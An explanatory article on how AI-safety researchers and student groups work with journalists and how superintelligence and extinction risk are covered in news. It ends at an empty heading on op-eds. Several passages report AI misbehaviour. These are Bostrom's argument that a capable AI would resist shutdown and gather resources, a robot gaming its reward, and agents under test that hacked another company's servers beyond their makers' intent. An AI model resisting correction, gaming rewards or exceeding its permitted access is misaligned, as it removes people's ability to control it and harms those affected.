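# AI safety in local and national news: how researchers and student groups approach the press, and why superintelligence is hard to report accurately

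## What is superintelligence, and how does a claim about it reach the news?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that would far outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, and experts disagree about how soon anyone could. It is a central worry in AI safety, a field of research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI. Many people in the field think such a system could escape human control, and some think it could kill all humans (extinction risk). For decades, the subject appeared mostly in technical papers, internet forums and science fiction. It entered general news in 2014 and returned prominently in 2023. By September 2026, local stations from Nevada to the Carolinas were carrying stories on whether AI might end humanity. Researchers and campaigners had long wanted that attention, but many of them are unhappy with the coverage.

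### What the word means

The British mathematician I. J. Good finished *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1964. In it he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. He estimated its value at a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth to the world, but granted that the value might be negative.

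In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He meant social skills and wisdom as well as scientific creativity. Most later definitions resemble this one. Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence would run on one computer or many, and whether it would be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are much worse than a single brain at many others (one cannot hold a conversation with the scientific community, for example).

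The definition of superintelligence that reporters now tend to encounter comes from a campaign. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, uses the word for systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". CBS News' September 2026 explainer, *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, borrowed that phrase for its own definition. Others use the word more loosely. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* points out that President Trump uses it as another name for AI in general.

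Good, Bostrom and the institute all require a superintelligence to outperform humans by a wide margin and across a broad range of tasks. A program that beats every human at chess is too narrow to qualify. Human-level AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), doesn't have the wide margin. In *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed*, a 2023 NPR interview, Scott Niekum, who runs an AI laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, described AGI as a system that can do most or all human tasks at least as well as a human. Bostrom treated human-level AI as an earlier stage and asked separately how long the step from there to superintelligence would take.

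Today's chatbots handle a wide range of requests, but they don't meet the definition either. Nor do AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into another AI company's servers, going well beyond what their makers had intended. That is alarming, but it doesn't show that the agents were better than everybody at everything.

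The argument that a superintelligence could escape control starts with how people build AI. Developers reward behaviour in training, and a system may learn something other than what they intended. In Niekum's example, a robot earns a reward for every inch it gets off the ground. Its makers hope it will jump, but it fetches a ladder. With a robot, someone notices and changes the reward. But Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a capable system with almost any goal has reason to resist such a change, because it won't reach its goal if people switch it off or alter it. He argued that it also has reason to gather resources, because they help with nearly everything. A system that outthinks its makers in every field, including hacking and persuasion, could act on those reasons. If it became that capable by improving itself, its makers might have little time to react. This is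 loss of control, which means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Extinction is a further step, and would follow if the system's goal left no room for people. Bostrom imagined a machine that turns the whole Earth into computing hardware to settle a mathematical conjecture.

Sceptics mostly object that the argument starts from a machine nobody yet knows how to build. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that today's systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected it to take years, if not decades, before AI matches human skills across the board. Others complain that the fear distracts from the benefits and moral problems that AI already brings. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a long *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, found that many prominent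 AI researchers held one of these views; one said he worried about the danger no more than about overpopulation on Mars. Some of the sceptics' old evidence is out of date (in 2015 AI could barely guide a robot through a door), and even a distant danger may need early work. But their case does not rest on that evidence alone. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review, found early signs of the relevant capabilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable loss of control, and described the risk as unusually ambiguous.

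### From an event to the local outlet

An editor needs a reason to run a story today rather than next month. Journalists call this a news peg. Good's argument has been available for sixty years, so it doesn't provide one, but a resignation, a break-in or a chief executive's warning does.

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, urged the industry to slow down. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies put more time into safeguards. By Sunday night, the Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose reports other outlets republish, had published *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (Veiga, 2026), which linked Amodei's warning to complaints from two former Anthropic researchers and to the summer's hacking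 incidents. The *Winnipeg Free Press* had the story on its site at 11.14 that evening. KTVN in Nevada and WWAY in the Carolinas ran it on Monday, with WWAY crediting the AP, and *The Vindicator* in Ohio had it on its site within the week.

A syndicated story is a report that one outlet or agency produces and many others carry. Readers see it under the name of their local outlet, but one reporter in Los Angeles chose the experts, the definitions and the order of the facts. Any mistake in the original will therefore appear in every copy, and a researcher who helps that reporter get a point right also helps dozens of newsrooms that would never have contacted the researcher.

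Local editors make small changes to a story. In *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (2026), ABC7 Los Angeles moved the dateline from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The *Free Press* page lists 1,583 words and the KTVN page 1,102, so someone may have cut the story, although the two publishing systems may count words differently.

Broadcasters supply stories to their local stations in much the same way. WTXL in Tallahassee ran a Scripps News item, *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026), under national news. A station can also localise a national story by finding someone nearby to comment on it. Denver7's *AI industry leaders warn of existential threat* did this with an academic from Metropolitan State University of Denver.

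The path was the same in 2014, when the story began with a tweet. Elon Musk wrote on 3 August that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" and recommended Bostrom's book. ABC News published *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (Newcomb, 2014) the next day, and an outlet in eastern Idaho took the story from ABC News Radio. The Idaho version mentioned that Musk had enjoyed *Guardians of the Galaxy* and gave one sentence to what the book was about.

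Campaigners can create their own news events. For its 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute assembled Nobel laureates, a duke and duchess, and figures from both the American left and right, and released an opinion poll alongside it. Hardin's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, included a contact address and quotations from more than a dozen people, which is most of what a reporter on a deadline needs. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) is timestamped 4.01 UTC on 22 October, one minute past midnight in New York. That suggests the institute had sent the text out early under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set hour. The institute soon listed AP, Fox, CNBC, CBS, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* among the outlets that had covered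 the statement.

A press release can supply a story's wording as well as its news peg. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) quotes a sentence from Hardin's press release but attributes it to the open letter. The signatories asked for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence can be built safely, and the quoted sentence omits the requirement for consensus.

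### Headlines, interviews and opinion pages

At most outlets an editor writes the headline, and the reporter may not see it before publication. Editors at The Korea Times ran Veiga's text but changed AP's headline, keeping its mention of a debate, dropping "new warnings" and adding the question "Could advanced models escape human control?" CBS based its headline on a remark by Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, so anyone who read only the headline would have missed Mitchell and West. Complaints about misleading coverage are nearly as old as the coverage itself. Brundage, in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, found many mischaracterisations of Bostrom's ideas. Khatchadourian, whose own article was published as "The Doomsday Invention", observed that both sides were being caricatured under headlines that suggested either doom or a reprieve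 from it.

A source's control over what appears depends on the kind of item. In a news report, the journalist gathers facts, attributes claims and decides how much space each person gets, so a researcher who talks for an hour may get only one sentence. An interview presents one person's answers at greater length, though usually not in full. NPR labelled its interview with Niekum as edited for length and clarity, and Michigan Public, a local station, carried the edited version.

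Opinion pages publish arguments. An editorial gives the outlet's own view and is usually unsigned. An op-ed is an article by an outside author, and a letter to the editor is a shorter reply from a reader to something the outlet published. Op-eds and letters give outsiders the most control over their argument, though not necessarily over the headline.

Online, readers can easily mistake an editorial for a news report. *AI insider warns humanity could be extinct by end of decade* (2026) has the headline of a news report, but it is an editorial in The Citizen, a South African newspaper. The word "opinion" appears in its web address but not in the title or summary shown when someone shares the link.

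### How the subject came into general news

- In the summer of 2014 Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became an unlikely best-seller with a public endorsement from Musk, and over the following year it drew praise from Bill Gates and a good deal of scorn from AI researchers.
- In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems for at least six months.
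- On 30 May 2023 hundreds of technology leaders and scientists signed a 22-word statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached the *New York Times* best-seller list within three weeks.
- On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched its call for a prohibition on superintelligence, which has since drawn more than 71,000 signatures and which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* placed in a line with the 2023 extinction statement.
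- In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and by the end of the month, according to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*, more than 1,000 staff of AI companies had signed a petition for a mechanism to slow development.
- On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in posts that The Straits Times put at over 170 million views within a week, and Amodei's call to slow down followed four days later.
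- That autumn Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, added a warning of his own, which Common Dreams reported together with fresh demands from members of Congress for regulation: "Superintelligence is arriving."

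## Should AI researchers talk to journalists, and how is an interview conducted well?

Talking to one news-agency reporter can affect the story in dozens of local outlets, but many researchers would rather not do it. Many early recruits to AI safety came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good with limited resources, and from LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. People in both communities have warned each other about reporters for years.

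### Whether to pick up the phone

Much of the cautious advice comes from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports local EA groups. CEA tells people not to give interviews on the spot, but to thank the reporter, offer to talk later, and look into the reporter's past work and the planned story before deciding whether to take part. It considers speaking to the press a skill, and thinks anyone who does it without training and practice takes a serious risk. Even a well-meaning reporter who has a short deadline and needs an interesting story can leave readers with a picture that the source doesn't recognise.

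In November 2022, CEA tightened its advice, telling group organisers to decline politely for a few weeks. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's best-known donors, had collapsed. When JKM, a forum user, asked how to handle a reporter's message, someone replied that "Rule 1 is don't talk to reporters" unless you know that the reporter has been accurate and fair on subjects you understand.

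Nathan Young, who writes on LessWrong, treats journalists as "a cross between hostile witnesses and demonic lawyers", a line that *How to Talk to Journalists* quotes as an example of what people in the field tell each other. Much of his complaint is about privacy. Young asks friends before repeating their remarks in public, but a reporter assumes the right to publish a stranger's remarks to hundreds of thousands of people unless the two have agreed otherwise.

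*How to Talk to Journalists* and its companion, *Why Talk to Journalists*, both from late 2025, argue that people in AI safety should talk to reporters. The author, a journalist who covers AI, signs only as utilistrutil but is probably Rocket Drew. The account's profile address contains the word "rocket", and a user called Rocket was the first author of a report by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues on MATS, a mentorship programme for AI safety researchers. The Information's staff profile, *Rocket Drew*, describes an AI reporter who used to work at MATS. Whoever wrote the posts knows the field well and, like any reporter, benefits when people in it agree to talk.

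The two camps disagree about how often interviews go wrong, and nearly all their evidence is anecdotal. When Young wrote his complaint, he had spoken to journalists about ten times and had two "fairly vague" memories of badly mangled quotes. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, reported that almost everyone he knew who had given an interview about the community in the previous ten years regretted it, though he conceded that he may have heard more about the bad cases than the good ones. He was commenting on *Revisiting EA's media policy* (Arepo, 2022), a forum post that criticised CEA's caution. Another commenter remembered, but couldn't find, a survey in which about a fifth of people in the news found the coverage of them badly wrong.

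By contrast, Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, has talked to perhaps hundreds of journalists and can think of about two cases that felt unfair or unfriendly. She writes in *Talking to Journalists* that she says yes to them as often as possible, arrives without much of an agenda and answers what they ask. A *New Yorker* writer called her "an oversharer", which she considers accurate. But she won't recommend her approach to others, because she doesn't know why it works for her. Reporters may respond to her friendliness, or her subject may make them more cooperative. She may also mind imperfect summaries less than Young does.

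The journalist thinks people in AI safety overestimate how common misquotation is because they think too much about one case. In February 2021 Cade Metz of *The New York Times* published "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", an article on the blogger Scott Alexander and the community around him. Many readers of the blog have never forgiven Metz for printing Alexander's real name. *Read More News*, by the first journalist, treats Metz's article as an exception, but again gives no count.

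A source who regrets an interview may not have done any harm by giving it. In 2014 or 2015 a reporter interviewed several members of an EA group in Seattle and then, by one member's account, wrote an article about how awful young people were for caring more about poverty abroad than about the opera. She felt her quote made her sound stupid. Two others who had read the article thought the group looked rather good in it, since a reader who objects to comparing causes was never going to join. Devin Kalish, another commenter, made the more general point that talking to the press may well be unwise for the person who does it, but that doesn't show it is bad for the cause.

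CEA also had an argument about the cause, which it calls the fidelity model. It holds that news reports often lose the nuance in EA's ideas, so wide but distorted coverage may be worse than none. Arepo replied that CEA offered only general anecdotes for this, not data, and that a rough version of an idea may do more good with a large audience than an exact version with a small one. His example was the animal rights movement, which altered Peter Singer's philosophical argument a good deal as it became popular. Arepo thinks the movement helped animals anyway, though this is also an impression.

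Caution can also backfire if the article appears anyway. A group that tells its friends to keep quiet will see a lot of coverage that quotes only its critics. *Why Talk to Journalists* says that company publicists and people who want faster AI development fill the gap. Arepo describes a reporter from *The Economist* who asked to visit a hotel for effective altruists in Blackpool. The organisers invited him, withdrew the invitation on a friend's advice, and turned him away when he came regardless. His article ended with a neighbouring hotelier's complaint about the noise. However, this episode mostly shows what can happen when a group invites a reporter and then refuses to let him in.

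The journalist also claims that a single quote can connect an ordinary AI story to extinction risk. The example given is a CNN report on a suicide that involved ChatGPT, in which an anonymous former OpenAI employee said that companies were rushing products out in an intense race. The quote widened the story, but the employee did not mention extinction, so the example supports a smaller claim than the journalist's.

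John Maxwell, another of Arepo's commenters, suggested half-jokingly that people flip a coin to decide whether to accept each interview request, then compare the articles. Without some such test, people who dislike an article they were interviewed for can't know whether it would have been worse, or would have appeared at all, if they had declined.

In the spring of 2023, when the pause letter was in the news, one advocate wanted the field to accept every interview, debate and cable segment it was offered. The advocate argued that the attention wouldn't last and that keeping it mattered much more than choosing words carefully, and cited Pete Buttigieg, who had gone from small-town mayor to household name by appearing everywhere. A critic replied that presenters press guests into roles, such as the enemy of the AI companies, and that it takes effort not to say things you don't believe. The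 critic added that global warming had received plenty of attention and had become a partisan issue.

CEA and the journalist disagree less than they seem to. Both want a source to find out what the story is about and settle on one to three points beforehand. But CEA expects few people without media training to do well, while the journalist thinks one post can cover the essentials. A little survey evidence supports the journalist's view. Science Media Centre NZ's *Desk Guide*, a handbook for scientists from a publicly funded body that connects them with reporters, cites evaluation surveys in which New Zealand scientists generally considered media work good for their careers. However, the centre exists to encourage such work, and scientists who had very bad experiences with the press may not have responded.

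When a reporter asks researchers about their own field and they can get even 15 minutes to prepare, talking seems better than declining, because the reporter will otherwise call someone else. The case for talking is much weaker for people whose employer forbids it or who have just met the reporter at a party.

### Preparing

How a source should speak to a reporter depends on why they are talking. The journalist recommends speaking on the record, under one's own name, when seeking coverage for new work or answering an unexpected call as an expert, since the name is much of what the expert contributes. The decision needs more thought when the source is leaking a document, has information the reporter wants, or is chatting at a social event.

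Reporters often need an answer within hours, and television reporters sometimes need one within minutes. Science Media Centre NZ says it is fine to ask a reporter to call back in 15 minutes, as long as the researcher then picks up. That is enough time to look up the reporter's last few articles.

*Engaging with the Press* (Tofel, 2024), a guide for public health researchers by a former president of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, divides reporters into specialists and generalists. Specialists may know things the source doesn't, and they will remember anyone who misleads them. A generalist may have started learning about the subject that morning. Sources are more likely to get a generalist when a story is bigger and more sudden, because editors run out of specialists, as they did in the first months of the pandemic. A researcher who gets a call during a week when extinction warnings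 are in the news should therefore expect to explain what an AI agent is before explaining why people worry about them.

Generalists also bring the habits of their usual beat. Tofel blames some of the politicised coverage of COVID-19 on the decision to hold briefings at the White House, where the reporters knew a lot about politics but little about medicine. If a political reporter asks which party AI regulation will help, a researcher can reasonably answer by explaining what the regulation would do.

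A source may ask the reporter questions too:

- What is the angle, and why run the story now?
- Who else are you talking to, and what have they told you?
- When is your deadline, and when will the piece come out?
- For broadcast, will it be live or recorded, and will I be debating anyone or taking calls?

The next step is to use these answers to pick the one to three points that matter most and word each one plainly, because details get lost between the source, the reporter and the editors. Science Media Centre NZ suggests writing down three points, choosing which to keep if there is time for only one, and cutting it to fewer than 12 words. It also suggests trying the explanation on a friend outside the field. For example, "Systems can learn goals their makers didn't intend" is eight words, and the robot that fetches a ladder when its makers wanted it to jump could illustrate it.

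### Agreeing terms

Everything a source tells a reporter is on the record unless the two have agreed on different attribution terms. Usage varies, but these terms usually mean the following.

| Term | What the reporter may publish | How the source appears |
|---|---|---|
| On the record | Everything | By name |
| On background | What the two have agreed | Usually by a description, such as "a researcher at the company" |
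| Deep background | The information | Not at all, not even by organisation |
| Off the record | Nothing from the conversation | Not at all |

An embargo, such as the one the Future of Life Institute apparently set for its 2025 statement, restricts only when a story can be published. Some reporters must ask an editor before agreeing to one.

AP's *News Values and Principles* (2024) warns staff that not everybody uses the terms in the same way, and requires them to discuss the ground rules explicitly before any interview that may involve anonymity. Sources often ask to go off the record when they mean on background. The journalist therefore suggests dropping the jargon and asking, "Whom will you attribute this to?" and "Will you quote me or paraphrase me?"

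A source and a reporter must agree on a term such as "off the record" before the source shares anything, because a reporter who has already heard the information has little reason to agree. The journalist's cautionary example is Lindsey Halligan, a US prosecutor who tried to put her messages to a reporter off the record after sending them. Someone who lets a detail slip can still ask to take it back, and a reporter who values the relationship may say yes, but doesn't have to.

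Accounts differ on whether a reporter's promise to a source is legally binding. According to *How to Talk to Journalists*, the norms are not legally binding and only the reporter's reputation enforces them. Tofel writes that US courts treat these promises as contracts, which fits the case law better. In 1991, in a source's lawsuit against a Minneapolis newspaper company, the Supreme Court held that press freedom does not exempt journalists from generally applicable laws. But Tofel adds that such promises are very hard to enforce, so in practice the source still relies on trust.

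Going off the record protects people less than they tend to think. The reporter can still confirm the information with someone else and attribute it to that person. The terms also cover only publication, so a source who wants the reporter to keep the conversation private has to ask for that separately. CEA advises sources to assume that anything they say before, during or after an interview may appear in print, and to leave out anything that would do damage there. It also warns against switching terms partway through, though the journalist sees no harm in this as long as both people agree each time.

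Speaking on background is most useful to employees of AI companies, who may know something important and could lose their jobs for saying it. They should also agree with the journalist on exactly how they will be described. "A researcher who viewed the document" is more credible to readers than "someone familiar with the matter," but it makes the source easier for the employer to identify.

Some outlets won't agree to any of this. AP's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* allows them only if the source is credible and has direct knowledge, the facts are important, and there is no other way to get them. Local papers may be stricter. In a 2005 survey reported by the Sun Journal, editors at 103 of 419 US newspapers, nearly all in small and mid-size markets, said they never allowed anonymous sources. The figure is old, but anyone who hopes to brief a local paper on background should ask early.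 Young asks reporters to treat the whole conversation as off the record and let him approve each quote, but some reporters he respects have refused, and some outlets forbid quote approval.

### During the interview

A source should give the most important point early, repeat it later in different words, and ask the reporter a question about it to check that it got across. Tofel recommends speaking in whole sentences, because an editor can't easily lift half of one, and he warns people new to dealing with the press against clever phrases that will circulate without their context. Advice from the microbiologist Siouxsie Wiles, published by Science Media Centre NZ, seems to conflict with this. She wants scientists to speak in sound bites that reporters can't resist, because reporters use only a fraction of what a source says. The two are compatible if the researcher would defend the memorable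 sentence on its own.

Reporters sometimes want an expert to supply a quote for a conclusion the reporter has already reached. That is harmless if the expert believes the conclusion, but Tofel thinks an expert who doesn't should let the reporter find someone else. He also considers the worst communication mistake of the pandemic's first two years to be officials' habit of stating as fact what they knew was uncertain. A researcher who tells a reporter that superintelligence will arrive by 2028, while privately thinking only that it might, is making the same mistake, and readers will be able to find the quote later if the prediction is wrong.

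When a question is off limits, a plain refusal works better than dodging. Reporters ask intrusive questions out of habit and often don't know that a subject is sensitive. In a few high-stakes interviews, they may also bluff, or rephrase a question and ask it again a few minutes later. For example, "Why do you think the chief executive fired them?" is a bluff if the reporter is trying to get the source to confirm that there were firings. An AI company employee should know both techniques, but a professor explaining a paper will rarely encounter them.

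If an unfamiliar reporter records the call, Tofel advises the source to record it too, though the law in some places requires telling the reporter. A few people ask to publish the interview. *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex* (Davis, 2024) presents an edited transcript of a conversation with Metz about his 2021 article.

### Denying a claim without spreading it

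If a reporter asks whether AI safety is a cult, commenters on CEA's advice recommend saying what is true without repeating the claim. For example, an interviewee could say that people in the field disagree about a great deal and work on ways to test and control AI systems. Most people's instinct is to say that it isn't a cult, but the commenters warn that this denial is a livelier quote than anything else the person will say. One of them had seen such a denial in the subheading of an otherwise friendly article, and readers of a headline like that come away thinking the group is nearly a cult. Leaving out the claim takes practice because people habitually repeat a question while answering it.

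They also offered a second reason, the backfire effect, in which a correction leaves people believing the false claim more firmly, but the evidence for it is shaky. The commenter who raised it linked to a paper and admitted that he hadn't checked whether anyone had replicated the result. Another, who had studied under one of the paper's authors, thought the research in general held up well but had seen no exact replications. Researchers have since disputed how often corrections backfire.

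Even without the backfire effect, the argument about quotes still supports the advice, mainly for print and edited broadcasts, where someone chooses which sentences to keep. For adversarial interviews, Science Media Centre NZ gives nearly opposite advice, which is to acknowledge the false claim, refute it briefly and return to the main point. This makes more sense on live television, because viewers have just heard the claim from the presenter and a guest who ignores it seems to have no answer. If nobody has asked about a false claim, a source who raises it risks being quoted repeating it when there was no need to answer it.

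### Live television

A newspaper reporter may talk to a source for half an hour and print 20 words, while a live television guest may get only two minutes but viewers hear everything they say. Wiles considers that an advantage because no editor can cut the context. But the guest can't correct a slip or restart an answer, and Science Media Centre NZ recommends asking for a recorded interview when the subject is contentious. Recording lets the guest fix mistakes, but the producer then chooses which clip to air.

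With so little time, a guest who only answers questions may never reach the point they came to make. The journalist recommends a method that politicians use, called address, bridge, communicate, develop. For example, a presenter might ask whether a new chatbot will take viewers' jobs when the guest has come to talk about safety testing. The guest first addresses the question by saying, "It will change some jobs, and I can't tell you which," and then bridges with, "We know even less about what else it can do." The guest then communicates the message, that nobody outside the company has tested the system for dangerous abilities, and develops it with an example. The journalist took the method from a Google summary and cites no research on whether it works.

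In an ordinary interview, the same method seems evasive. The reporter has time to notice that the question went unanswered, ask it again and, if the interviewee bridges a second time, write that they would not say. The reporter has also called to learn something, and the journalist calls the method "too uncooperative" for that setting. CEA differs slightly. It considers some awkwardness with the reporter acceptable for the sake of a clear quote, because the interviewee is really talking to the readers. That may justify returning to a point, but not skipping the answer. Television guests also need to answer the question before bridging, because viewers have seen enough politicians dodge questions to notice when a guest does.

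### "Will AI kill us all?"

A presenter with half a minute left may well ask this. Here is a poor answer from a worried researcher:

> "Well, we're not saying killer robots are coming. It depends what you mean by AI, and there's a big literature on instrumental convergence. My own p(doom) is maybe ten per cent, but that's conditional on no pause, and some of my colleagues are above ninety."

The answer opens by denying something the presenter hadn't said, which makes "killer robots" the phrase most likely to be clipped. Viewers won't know that "instrumental convergence" is the technical name for Bostrom's argument about resources and being switched off. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, but the researcher doesn't say which catastrophe or by when. The answer then ends with a more alarming number from somebody who isn't there, and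 viewers never hear why anyone is worried. To its credit, the answer is candid about disagreement and mentions that the estimate depends on what people do.

At an ordinary speaking pace, 20 seconds is about 55 words. The same researcher could use them like this:

> "It could, though nobody knows how likely that is, and some researchers think the danger is remote. But companies are trying to build AI that beats people at almost every mental task, and nobody has shown how to keep a system like that under control. I want someone to show that before anyone builds it."

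The first two words answer the question, and the rest of the sentence qualifies them before the presenter can interrupt. The second sentence gives a reason that viewers could easily repeat to others. The last is clearly the speaker's opinion. However, the answer leaves out the probability, any timescale and the sceptics' reasons, and it doesn't distinguish loss of control from extinction, which is a further step. A producer who wants a shorter clip can also keep "It could" and cut everything after it, which only a live interview fully prevents.

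A sceptical researcher has the same 20 seconds and the same problem:

> "I don't expect it to. That would take a machine that outthinks people at nearly everything, and nobody knows how to build one. I could be wrong about how soon somebody will build it, so research on how to control it is worth funding. But people are using AI to commit fraud today, and I'd deal with that first."

This leaves out the possibility that a less capable system could help people do something catastrophic. The speaker also treats the order of priorities as settled, although a government could work on fraud and control at the same time. Neither researcher can fill these gaps without running over, so each has to decide beforehand which omission they mind least.

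### After publication

A source can send the reporter links, figures and second thoughts on the day of the interview, and can invite the reporter to check a technical passage before the deadline. Changes are harder after publication. Reporters hate making corrections, according to *Read More News*, and at better outlets a request starts a slow internal process that can count against the reporter.

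Tofel still recommends asking promptly, and with evidence, for a correction when an important fact is wrong. He is less hopeful about complaints over interpretation or omissions, because corrections columns exist for errors of fact. Those complaints are better suited to a letter to the editor. Someone who believes they were misquoted but has no recording should raise it modestly, since few people can take good notes on what they are saying. Broadcasters rarely correct anything, so a television guest has even more reason to get the wording right beforehand.

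Complaints about a headline should go to the reporter first, even though somebody else probably wrote it. Young tries to prevent the problem by giving quotes only to reporters who will take responsibility for their headlines. When he wrote about this, he had asked two reporters, and one had agreed. Other forum users objected that reporters at many outlets don't control their headlines, in which case the condition may turn away a careful reporter because of a colleague's decision.

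Sources do better when they stay in touch with reporters. A reporter who has had two useful conversations with a researcher is likely to call that researcher when there is major news, and will start with a better understanding of the subject.

### When a journalist comes to a group's event

Reporters can turn up at student and local group events without warning. Members who came for a social evening speak casually and don't realise that a reporter may quote them. Some work in government or for employers who require approval before contact with the press, and they may wonder whether they have to leave. CEA considers it essential that organisers who know of a visit tell members in advance, so that each can decide whether to come and whether to speak.

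When a reporter asks to attend an event, the organiser can ask what the story is about and agree terms for the whole room. For instance, the talk might be on the record, while the reporter asks permission before quoting anyone's conversation. It helps to name one or two people who are prepared and happy to give interviews, and to remind everyone at the start who the reporter is and which outlet sent them. If a reporter turns up unannounced, the organiser can make the same announcement on the spot, and anyone who isn't ready can offer to talk another day.

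None of this guarantees a favorable article. A member of a Berlin EA group remembers a journalist who sat through the presentations and long discussions at two meetups, seemed entirely sincere, and then wrote a piece so subtly mocking that friends had to point out the mockery. The member also had good experiences with reporters, including one who later changed careers and joined the movement.

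## How do student groups and volunteers get into local newspapers and onto local television?

Reporters call researchers but rarely call student clubs or small groups of volunteers, which usually have to seek coverage themselves. They can write a letter or an op-ed, send a press release, hold a protest, or email a reporter a story idea. Students can also ask their university's press office to write about them.

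The fullest instructions come from PauseAI, which has campaigned since 2023 for a worldwide pause in developing the most powerful AI and has volunteers in dozens of cities. It suggests that a local group choose a media outreach coordinator to write letters and op-eds, encourage other members to write them, keep in touch with local journalists and send press releases before big events.

PauseAI wants coverage mainly as a way to put pressure on politicians. In its sample plan, a US group tries to win public support from a representative and two senators for a treaty to halt development of the most advanced AI. The group would publish ten op-eds and letters in local newspapers, get constituents to make 50 phone calls and send 50 letters, hold events that reporters might cover, and meet congressional staff. The plan is based on the assumption that politicians respond more to highly visible causes.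 *Writing to Newspapers*, a PauseAI volunteer project, adds that politicians monitor newspapers to find out what voters think. If so, even a letter with few readers could matter if a senator's staff see it.

These guides show what PauseAI intends, but not how many groups have published ten pieces or whether any politician noticed. Letters, articles and broadcasts that appeared are better evidence of what works, though they make these efforts look more successful than they are, because rejected letters and protests that nobody covered go unrecorded.

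### Letters to the editor

A letter to the editor takes the least effort, since the writer doesn't need an event, a contact or any credentials. *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution* allows letters of up to 250 words and requires the writer's name, town and contact details. It prints these rules below op-eds such as Kyler's *Humanity must adopt AI safeguards before it's too late* (2026).

Editors also like a letter to respond to something in the paper. On 22 September 2026, ten days after Amodei's call to slow down, the *Los Angeles Times* printed three letters on AI. Each named the article that had prompted it, and none of those articles was more than six days old. Smaller papers may allow more time. *AI needs guardrails* (2026), a letter in Pennsylvania's Tribune-Review, answered an article from 16 days earlier. It complained that the paper had put a positive spin on AI, recommended a *Time*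 article about an AI company and, a few sentences in, raised the possibility of "permanent loss of human control". Volunteers could copy this pattern, because it starts from a subject the editor has already judged worth covering.

A week earlier, the same paper, the Tribune-Review, had printed *Driving off the AI cliff* (2026), another letter about uncontrolled AI, so running one letter on the subject doesn't seem to stop an editor from running another. In coastal Georgia, a letter in the Bryan County News' *Letters to the editor* (2026) began with the billions of dollars that investors are betting on AI, then covered the water and energy that data centres need, and then experts' warnings about AI itself. Sceptics use the letters page too. In Vermont, the Addison Independent's *Artificial Intelligence has plenty of drawbacks* replied to the paper's own series on AI, granting that fears of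 imminent catastrophe may be overblown but complaining that the technology is dehumanising.

Editors don't seem to check a letter's reasoning very hard. In *The only way to slow AI is to stop building power plants*, one of the three Los Angeles letters, Debes (2026) doubted that any kill switch would stop a smarter AI. He relied partly on the chemist Ilya Prigogine's theory of systems, such as hurricanes, that organise themselves while energy flows through them, and concluded that AI will naturally grow more complex as long as it has electricity. The theory doesn't show that, since a data centre can run the same model all year without the model getting any cleverer. But the *Times* printed his letter first and put its conclusion in the headline, so a large readership saw a warning about loss of control supported by a bad argument.

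It helps to have somebody else read a draft, which is what happens at PauseAI's letter-writing workshops. They are for volunteers who already know the basic arguments. The organiser explains why press coverage matters and gives some tips, and then everyone writes for 20 to 30 minutes. Half an hour is enough for 250 words. The volunteers comment on each other's drafts, and the organiser asks each of them to submit to a specific newspaper. Letters written in the same room may sound alike, and an editor who receives four of them may suspect a campaign and print none. It would help if each person answered a different article and gave their own reason for caring.

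None of the letters above shows that the workshops succeed, since plenty of people write to newspapers without anyone organising them.

### Op-eds

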